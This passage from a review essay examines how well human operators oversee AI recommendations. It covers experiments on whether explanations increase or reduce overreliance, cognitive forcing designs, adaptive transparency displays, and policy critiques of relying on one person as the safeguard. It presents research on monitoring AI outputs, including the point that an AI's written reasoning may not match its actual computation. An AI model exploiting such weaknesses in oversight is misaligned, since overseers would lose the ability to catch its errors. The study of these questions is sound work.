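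Both this meta-analysis and the 1993 experiment also varied the automation, not the explanations. Automation takes over some of the operator's work, whereas an explanation gives the operator more to read and leaves the system's work unchanged. To apply the findings to explanations, one has to assume that the explanation saves effort, that operators let it replace their own analysis much as they would let a machine do it, and that they miss more errors by checking less than the explanation reveals. The transparency experiments mostly found no sign of saved effort in workload ratings. Mercado's participants rejected far more wrong recommendations when the display marked uncertainties, which suggests that an explanation can reveal more errors than it causes operators to miss.

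The most plausible of these assumptions is that explanations replace the operator's own analysis. An operator who gets a paragraph of reasons for rerouting a convoy can read it instead of thinking about the roads. The system is no more automated than before, but the operator has in effect handed over more of the thinking.

### When an explanation makes the system look competent

Explanations may also change what people accept without affecting their workload. A system that gives reasons resembles a person who knows the subject. If people trust it more because of that resemblance, they will accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. In signal detection terms, their response bias c will fall while their sensitivity d′ stays about the same.

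In the best-known test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They criticised earlier experiments for using AI systems that were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that makes people follow such a system raises their accuracy, so those experiments couldn't distinguish explanations that inform people from explanations that merely persuade them.

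In two of the tasks, participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative. One task used 50 beer reviews and the other used 50 book reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third task used 20 logic questions like those in the US law school admission test, each with four possible answers, and the AI was right on 65% of them. About 100 online workers took part in each condition, and they learned after each answer whether it was right.

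Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. On the reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. Another also highlighted the words that favoured the opposite answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. No automatic method was adequate for the logic questions, so the experimenters used a test-preparation book to write a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, in the same style. Workers could therefore see a well-argued case for a wrong answer, which Mercado's participants never did.

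Help from the AI improved accuracy on all three tasks, but showing explanations with the confidence figure did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing the figure alone. On the beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time, those with the confidence figure 89%, and those who also saw the simplest explanation 88%.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining only the AI's own answer tended to make workers more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. For the beer reviews, this means a lower correct rejection rate, because a review could only be positive or negative. The same doesn't necessarily follow for the logic questions, where a worker could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more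 likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The AI was right about 42 beer reviews and wrong about 8, so a one-percentage-point gain on the 42 would offset a loss of more than five points on the 8.

On the book reviews, by contrast, the simplest explanation raised accuracy on the AI's errors by about 5% compared with showing confidence alone. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so workers may have seen early on that the AI was unreliable. One worker stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers. How much an explanation persuades people seems to depend on whether they can see for themselves that the system makes mistakes.

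Bansal and colleagues also asked workers how they had used the AI, and classified a sample of the answers. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on the beer reviews and 32% on the book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% on these two tasks said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and 2% did on the logic questions. This is some of the most direct evidence about what people do with the effort they save, but it is rough, because people don't always know or report what they did, and the experiment didn't measure workload or checking.

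When the AI's confidence was low, workers who saw arguments for two answers were more cautious, agreeing with the AI less often than workers who saw only the argument for its answer. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, since a worker can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

### Explanations that invite rejection

If people respond to how good the reasons look, then reasons that look bad should make them reject more advice, whether or not the advice is right. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found this in an experiment reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

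In one experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI gave a recommendation for each biography, and six of the 14 were wrong. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors. One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "students", and a third also saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife". The recommendations were the same in all three groups, so any difference between the groups had to come from the explanations.

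Neither kind of explanation improved accuracy, which was 59.5% without an explanation, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered words. The differences were not statistically significant. With explanations, people did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation without reading the biographies, which would have given an accuracy of 57.1%.

The explanations did change what people rejected. People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. They also rejected its recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's university summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* But they rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Across both groups with explanations, people who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of its recommendations,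 compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest.

As critics of explanations fear, people who saw the job-related words corrected fewer of the AI's errors in men's biographies than people who saw no explanation. The AI had called these men professors when they were teachers, and had highlighted sensible-looking words in support. The number of corrected errors did not change for women's biographies, and the fall across all the biographies was too small to be conclusive.

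The people with explanations also took longer, averaging about 12.5 minutes compared with just over 10 for those without. Some of the extra time went on fairness questions that only they had to answer, but nothing suggests that they let errors pass because the explanations had made the work quicker. An explanation can persuade even an attentive reader, and in that case more time or attention would not solve the problem.

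Schoeffer and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no information about the system. People sometimes trusted a system with placebic explanations about as much as one with real explanations. We would expect this if people trust a system more simply because it gives a reason. However, people who report more trust do not necessarily accept more wrong advice.

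### Written rationales from language models

Highlighted words are a crude explanation. A language model can write a fluent paragraph in favour of almost any recommendation, which ought to make the effect stronger. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied such paragraphs in a real competition. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 proposed solutions to a global health problem. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

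Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners with AI also made better decisions, whether or not they saw its rationales. Adding rationales did not improve decisions further, though Lane and colleagues report that it increased compliance. Agreement was higher when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, so screeners may have treated a coherent rationale as a sign of sound judgement. There was also some evidence that the rationales led them to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

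The experiment supports Bansal and colleagues' conclusion with a newer kind of system and a more realistic job, although it does not replicate their tasks. It is harder to interpret as a case of easy work, because the working-paper version by Lane and Boussioux reports the effect under high cognitive load. These screeners may have relied on the rationales because they had too much to do. The AI's errors are also difficult to count, because a right answer is harder to define for an early-stage idea than for a beer review.

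*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that some other experiments found that people performed better with explanations than with recommendations alone, but many found that explanations made people worse at knowing when to rely on the AI. Explanations can also make an AI seem more useful and make people more confident without improving their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 53% of workers on the beer-review task found adaptive explanations useful when an expert had chosen the highlights, compared with 38% when the AI had chosen them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

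### When it is reasonable not to check

Defenders of operators reply that accepting advice without checking it is often sensible when a system is nearly always right. In 2000, Moray and Inagaki made this point about the early complacency experiments. They argued that missed failures do not prove complacency, because even someone who looked at each gauge as often as they should would miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often a person looked with how often they should have looked.

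This is a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures students detected, not how often they checked the system. It explains the results less well for the students whose system consistently missed almost half of all malfunctions, since few people would call such a system reliable enough to ignore. But those students also had two other tasks, and nobody had told them how important each task was.

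The reply is stronger for online workers. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct review. A worker who always followed the AI, without reading the reviews, would have earned $2.10 from these payments. One who matched the 89% average of the group shown the confidence figure would have earned only about 12 cents more. The experimenters added a 50-cent bonus for scoring above 90% so that blind agreement would not be the best strategy, but workers who doubted they could earn it had little reason to read carefully. An inspector who might pass a faulty aircraft part has much more to lose and may treat explanations differently.

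Rationally saving effort can justify routinely accepting advice from an AI that is right 84% of the time, but it does not fully account for the effect of explanations. The AI was just as accurate for the workers who saw explanations as for those who saw only its confidence. If explanations made people accept more of its errors, greater accuracy did not justify the extra trust. The extra acceptance would make sense only if the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, or saved them enough time to outweigh the additional mistakes. Some of the workers who read faster may have thought the explanations did so. Whether the time saved is worth the mistakes depends on how much effort it takes to check a particular answer.

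## The view that the effort of checking matters more than total workload

Some researchers think designers should focus on the effort of checking each AI output rather than on total workload. A busy operator may still check every output if each check takes a second or two, while an operator with an easy job may check nothing if checking means redoing the AI's work.

Researchers who hold this view disagree about what to do. Some want to make checking so easy that operators choose to do it. Others doubt that operators will choose to check, and want displays that require some thought before anyone can accept the AI's advice.

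### Cheaper checks

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 online participants. They tested the idea that people decide whether to use an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If people do this, overreliance should fall when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more.

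Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Someone guessing at random among the four exits would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, so a much higher rate would mean that people were following the AI.

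Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

In the first experiment, which had 340 participants, those without an explanation accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on either, although the estimate for medium mazes leaned towards a benefit. On hard mazes, people with the path accepted fewer wrong exits, and an exploratory analysis found that they were also more accurate overall. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as tracing a path through it, so the path saves almost no effort there, whereas in a large maze tracing is much quicker than searching.

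The form of the explanation mattered too. Another group got the path in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up") and had to match each word to a step. On medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong exits than participants who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who got no explanation.

They did not do worse, however. If merely getting an explanation made people trust the AI more, they should have accepted more wrong exits with the written directions than with the suggestion alone. But the experimenters had tried to keep trust out of the task, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was, so the result is weaker evidence about a fluent system that presents itself as an expert.

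In a small follow-up on hard mazes, the experimenters made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For 15 others, it continued in blue beyond the wall, and none of those 15 accepted a wrong exit. Few real systems could offer an explanation like the blue path, because software that can detect that a path crosses a wall, which it must do to colour it, could reject the path before anyone saw it.

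The fourth experiment varied the reward. On hard mazes, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was larger. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Each of 76 participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and a maze that also had an explanation for fewer credits. The lower amount started at 50 credits, then fell when the participant chose the explanation and rose when they refused it, until it approached the point where they had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

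The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most. But the choices suggest that participants meant to use the explanations. Someone who planned to accept every suggestion unread would have had no reason to pay for an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account explains some earlier disappointing results. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people could easily judge the reviews unaided, and the arguments about the logic questions were hard to follow, so checking the explanation didn't take much less effort than working out the answer in either task. Vasconcelos and colleagues also cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Clinicians in a crowded clinic may not have time to check even an explanation that seems quick to check in a laboratory.

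The maze experiments are a case favourable to this view, because every explanation showed exactly whether the suggestion was right. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article about the experiments, Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself. She suggested researchers may need to build some.

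### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld take the argument further in *In Search of Verifiability*. They say an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Knowing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough.

A maze allows this kind of verification. If an AI says that a route leads to a certain exit and draws it, a person can confirm the answer by following the route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

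When the task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, highlighting the words that most influenced the AI does not make its answer easier to check. A highlighted word such as "wonderful" shows the reader why the AI called the review positive, but the rest of the sentence may show that the writer was being sarcastic. To find out, the reader has to read the review, which was the whole task.

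Whether highlighting helps someone check an AI's answer depends on the task. If someone asks for the date of a battle and the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives it, they can check the answer by reading that sentence. A small change to the task can make a good explanation useless. If a person has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path drawn to one of them gives no information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest paths to all three would help, but they did not test this.

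Even in the simple maze, checking the AI's path can prove that an exit is reachable but not that it is unreachable. If the path goes through a wall, the AI may have missed a legal one, so an operator who finds the flaw still has to solve the maze.

Fok and Weld illustrate this with an imaginary AI that classifies images and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let a person see whether it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both would catch all of the AI's errors, but the explanations don't include the right answer.

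Sometimes an explanation exposes a mistake without proving any answer right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld doubt that operators can depend on such cases. An AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons. It can also be right when its explanation is bad, and an operator who then rejects the answer makes a mistake.

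For other tasks, no explanation could let the operator verify the AI's answer before deciding. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

Many researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning they accurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verification when someone is making a single decision, because how the AI found a path through a maze doesn't affect whether the path is legal. Faithfulness is more useful to an engineer looking for faults in the system.

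To support this view, Fok and Weld classified nearly 30 results from published experiments. They concluded that explanations helped people outperform both the AI alone and people alone only where the explanations allowed verification. In a few other experiments, people with explanations also outperformed both, but so did people who saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. This evidence is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were published, and it is easier to see that an explanation allowed verification after learning that it helped. It would be a stronger test to classify the explanations before running the experiment.

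The idea would also explain why heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, but not the radiologists, reject the AI's errors, since a highlighted spot is much easier to verify on a circuit board than on a chest X-ray.

### A rule for deciding whether to check

We can write the operator's choice as a simple rule. Checking an output is worth the effort if

p × q × L > C.

Here p is the chance of an error as the operator perceives it, and q is the chance that a check will reveal the error if there is one. L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and C is the effort of checking, in the same units as L.

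Suppose the operator thinks that 2% of outputs are wrong, that a check reveals 60% of errors, and that accepting a wrong output is as bad as spending 200 units of effort. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 200 = 2.4 units of effort. The operator skips the check if it takes 20 units, but makes it if a better display reduces the effort to 2 units.

But the same display may also make the AI look more reliable. If the operator thinks that only 1% of outputs are wrong, the check is worth 1.2 units, and the operator skips even the easier check. Even a check that revealed every error would be worth 0.01 × 1 × 200 = 2 units, which is no more than the effort it takes.

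The table shows what happens over 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are actually wrong.

| | Costly check | Cheap check | Cheap check, but the AI looks more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of error (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Effort of one check (C) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of one check (p × q × L) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Does the operator check? | No | Yes | No |
| Total effort spent on checks | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
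| Errors caught, out of 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The operator spends the most effort on checking in the only case where they catch any errors. Reducing the effort of each check raises the total effort, because the operator starts doing checks they used to skip. A designer aiming for the lowest workload would therefore choose one of the two displays with which the operator misses all 20 errors. This is the main reason to reject total workload as a target.

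The third column shows the danger that critics of persuasive explanations have in mind. But a lower p can be justified. Suppose a display marks 100 of the 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 11 of the 20 errors are among them. An operator who understands the marks will estimate an 11% chance of error for marked outputs and 1% for the others. The low-effort check is then worth 13.2 units on a marked output and 1.2 on any other, so the operator checks only the marked ones.

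That operator makes 100 checks instead of 1,000 and catches about 7 errors instead of 12. Effort and losses total 2,880 units, compared with 3,600 for checking everything. The marks have made supervision more efficient, but more errors get through. Someone whose only aim is to catch errors would prefer the operator to check everything.

The maze experiment with bonuses is a rough test of the rule. If participants thought that the AI was wrong on one maze in five and that a check would always lead them to the right exit, checking was worth ten cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. They did accept fewer wrong exits with the larger bonus. But participants in the first experiment got no bonus, and the highlighted path still helped them on hard mazes. They must have cared about the right answer for other reasons, and a few said they enjoyed the task. The L in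 the rule has to include motives like these.

Operators may also bear only part of the loss from a mistake, with the rest falling on patients or customers. If an operator loses 200 units but the total loss is 2,000, even the check that takes 20 units of effort is worth making, since 0.02 × 0.6 × 2,000 = 24. An operator who considers only their own loss will still skip it, which gives an employer a reason to require it.

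### Making people think first

The second camp doubts that operators evaluate each output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggested that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that impression to decide when to follow its advice. If operators relying on such an impression have stopped reading explanations, making the explanations clearer will be of little use to them.

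Their remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative.

In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate, each from a list of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

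Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much each replacement reduced carbohydrate and how similar its flavour was. One version of this display also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

The experimenters compared these displays with three forcing designs, all of which used the same explanation. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, and could then change their choice. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Results did not differ significantly among the three, so the table combines them. The first three rows cover which ingredient people chose to remove.

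| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

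With forcing, people correctly rejected the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove 52% of the time, up from 36% without it. But they still did much worse on these meals than people who had never seen the AI's advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, people accepted the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference too small to be conclusive.

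Forcing did not improve overall performance across the meals, either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67% with forcing. Some of the extra rejections probably came from general caution. Forcing may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

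People accepted fewer of the AI's errors with forcing, but rated the task as equally difficult with and without it. A single difficulty rating is a crude measure of workload, but this result suggests that forcing people to think need not make the task feel harder. This may be because waiting 30 seconds takes time but little effort, and people who have to wait anyway may use the time to look at the meal.

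Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that when the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average dislike was fairly small, though. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the drop in their wish to use the system was not statistically significant.

The dislike was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought. They liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the immediate explanations, but they also seem to have benefited the most. Their acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among people with a low need for cognition, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

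The researchers worried that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy demanding thought and those who enjoy it less. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Only the first group improved significantly on the whole decision, from 2% to 11%.

### Questions about plans and partial explanations

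Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on execution plans, in which a language model describes the steps it will take to fulfil a request. These plans can be long, so judging one is a bigger decision than choosing an ingredient. Each of the 214 participants completed five writing tasks, which included analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. They saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it, and judged how ready both were.

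The experimenters inserted an error into three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so an error in the plan also affected the draft. The errors were plausible, and finding them required some understanding of the task.

Before giving a final judgement, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption the AI had made in it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

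The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase workload, which participants rated after each task with questions based on NASA-TLX. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, however. Asking both questions appeared to be no better than asking one, and possibly worse. Designers therefore can't choose a forcing question by asking users which they find most useful, or assume that more questions will produce better checking.

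Each faulty plan contained a different error, so the experiment cannot show which kinds of error the questions help people find. Errors were also far more common than an operator would expect from a good system.

Designers can also leave out part of the explanation. De Jong, Paananen and Tag tried this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left people to work out the rest.

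Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although the effect varied with task difficulty and people's need for cognition. This result is consistent with both views, because a partial explanation requires some thought but may also leave much less to do than solving the problem alone. Fok and Weld similarly predicted that highlighting 90% of a path through a maze would reduce the effort of checking enough to be useful.

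### The cost of requiring effort

One objection is that forced effort tires people, who will then check badly or find ways around the requirement. Programmers who review AI-written code also worry about fatigue. Forcing didn't increase the difficulty ratings in the meal experiment, and the question about assumptions didn't increase workload in the writing experiment. But the meal experiment took about 15 minutes on average and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither shows what happens to someone who answers the same question a hundred times a day for months.

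The time alone can be prohibitive. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. A 30-second wait before each one would take more than 37 hours of staff time a day.

People could also satisfy a forcing design without thinking. An operator who has to choose before seeing the AI's advice can choose at random and then switch to whatever the AI suggests. The questions about plans had no right or wrong answers, so a tired user could pick the first option on the list. The experiments encouraged effort in ways an ordinary workplace may not, such as offering the chance of a bonus for good written feedback on the plans.

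One reply is to combine cognitive forcing with explanations that make verification easy. Fok and Weld point out that such explanations should also make cognitive forcing less demanding. An operator might have to check one source or compare one measurement before accepting an output. This would be less tiring than reconsidering the whole decision, and would still prevent the operator from accepting the advice without looking at any evidence.

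Another reply is to require effort only some of the time. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially. Software would predict these cases, partly from the AI's uncertainty and partly from the operator's need for cognition. They did not test such a system. A prediction that depends heavily on the AI's uncertainty would also miss errors the AI makes confidently.

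### Fitting the explanation to the operator's workload

A display could also vary the amount of explanation as the operator's workload changes. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built and tested such a system. They wanted it to be transparent enough to keep people from trusting it too much or too little, without overloading them.

In their simulated missions, a person searched 15 buildings as quickly as possible. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching in heavy armour took about seven seconds and was safe. Searching in light armour took three seconds, but the person lost another 20 seconds if there were gunmen inside. The least detailed display showed the robot's finding and recommendation. A second added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and a third gave even more information.

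The system estimated trust and workload from behaviour because it could not observe them directly. It treated following the robot's advice as a sign of trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload. It then used a mathematical model to predict how each level of transparency would probably change the person's trust and workload, and chose the level for the next building based on those predictions. Akash and colleagues compared three versions of this method with a display that did not adapt, and concluded that adapting the transparency can improve the joint performance of the person and the robot.

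Performance on this task combines speed with correct choices, so the conclusion does not show that people rejected more of the robot's wrong advice. The workload estimate is also a problem, because a person may respond slowly when they are overloaded or when they are examining the evidence. If the system mistakes careful checking for overload, it could remove the information while the person is using it.

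Conklin and colleagues propose a different way to estimate workload for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer networks. The sailor in their example is responsible for a display covering nearly a thousand devices, along with other duties. An AI examines suspicious events and writes out its reasoning, which the sailor is supposed to review. Many alerts are harmless or impossible to fix at sea, so sailors learn to ignore the display.

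The proposed system would estimate workload from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby ships or other contacts would indicate a high workload, as would three or more manoeuvres within an hour, an open torpedo tube or a position near the surface. The sailor would not have to wear sensors, and a sailor who reads slowly and carefully would not appear overloaded.

For each alert, the system would choose among four actions. It could handle the alert automatically and keep a record, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a review of all the steps, or send the case to specialists on shore if the submarine could communicate. When workload was high, the sailor would see only the most serious alerts, each with one step highlighted, and would review more of the reasoning in quieter periods. The system would separately estimate the risk of a cyberattack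 and show alerts more readily when an outside connection was open.

The design uses ideas from both camps. A single highlighted step takes little effort to check. The system would also sometimes require sailors to review cases it could have handled alone, so that they stay in practice and don't come to trust it too much. It would record every alert it hid, for later inspection.

This proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues describe its central claim as a hypothesis: data about the submarine's surroundings can predict how well a sailor reviews the AI's reasoning. The thresholds for high workload still need to be calibrated against real records. If the system highlights the wrong step, checking that step could save effort but catch few errors. Conklin and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI's written reasoning often does not match the computation that produced its answer.

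## The view that a single operator should not be the main safeguard

The submarine design, like the others so far, relies on one person to catch the AI's mistakes. Some researchers in policy and engineering doubt that any display can make one person a dependable safeguard. In their view, an organisation should first have to show that its system is fit to use and that the people supervising it actually correct its errors.

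### Oversight rules and the people who carry them out

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can get round such a rule by adding someone who approves everything. Another 14 stress that officials remain free to override the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which in practice means the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

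Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption that people can do this. Police in London who used live facial recognition were free to reject its matches, but they judged them to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake and often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

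Green doesn't expect explanations to solve the problem. He cites Bansal and colleagues' finding that people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with explanations. He also cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

Green's more general argument extends Bainbridge's. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to correct the predictions. Green thinks judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

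That is plausible for predictions such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but not for the large mazes or the Siemens circuit boards, where explanations made the AI's answers easier to check. Green also mentions one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green's other objection is that an ineffective check can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias in such programs, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the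 score if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's worries about its quality still apply if it does.

Relying on an operator can also shift blame onto them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called sloppy. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

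### How much a person adds to a capable system

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure an operator's influence. They ask how uncertain the final action still is once we know what the automation recommended. If the recommendation settles the matter, the operator has no influence. If it tells us nothing about what will happen, the operator has all of it. For a system that makes a recommendation and leaves the final choice to a person, the formula is

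responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the final action and Y is the recommendation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the recommendation.

As a simple example, suppose an AI recommends acting in half of all cases and holding back in the other half, and the operator overrides 20% of each kind of recommendation. The final actions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

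−(0.2 × log₂ 0.2) − (0.8 × log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits,

and the operator's responsibility is 72%. If the AI improves and the operator now overrides only 2% of its recommendations, the same calculation gives about 14%.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a person to decide whether to fire. They assumed that the operator has information the machine lacks, knows how accurate the machine is and combines the two sources in the best possible way. Even so, the operator's share always falls as the machine's sensitivity (d′) rises, if the operator's sensitivity stays the same. In their main numerical example, the share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and almost to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive.

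The operator keeps more influence if they weigh the possible mistakes very differently from the machine's designers, for instance if they consider hitting a civilian much worse than the designers do. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference in weighting raises the operator's share of influence from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

However, the figure measures influence, not errors caught. In the example above, an operator who overrode a random 20% of recommendations would also score 72%. A low score can be appropriate for a sensible person working with an excellent machine. But it is odd to call someone with a low score the main safeguard, or to put most of the blame on them when something goes wrong.

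Douer and Meyer also expect that people who contribute very little may lose motivation, or may try to feel involved by interfering more than they should. Operators may check less as errors become rarer, because each check is then less worthwhile.

### People and AI compared with either alone

If operators could reliably tell good advice from bad, a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

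Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggested giving both topics less attention in future work.

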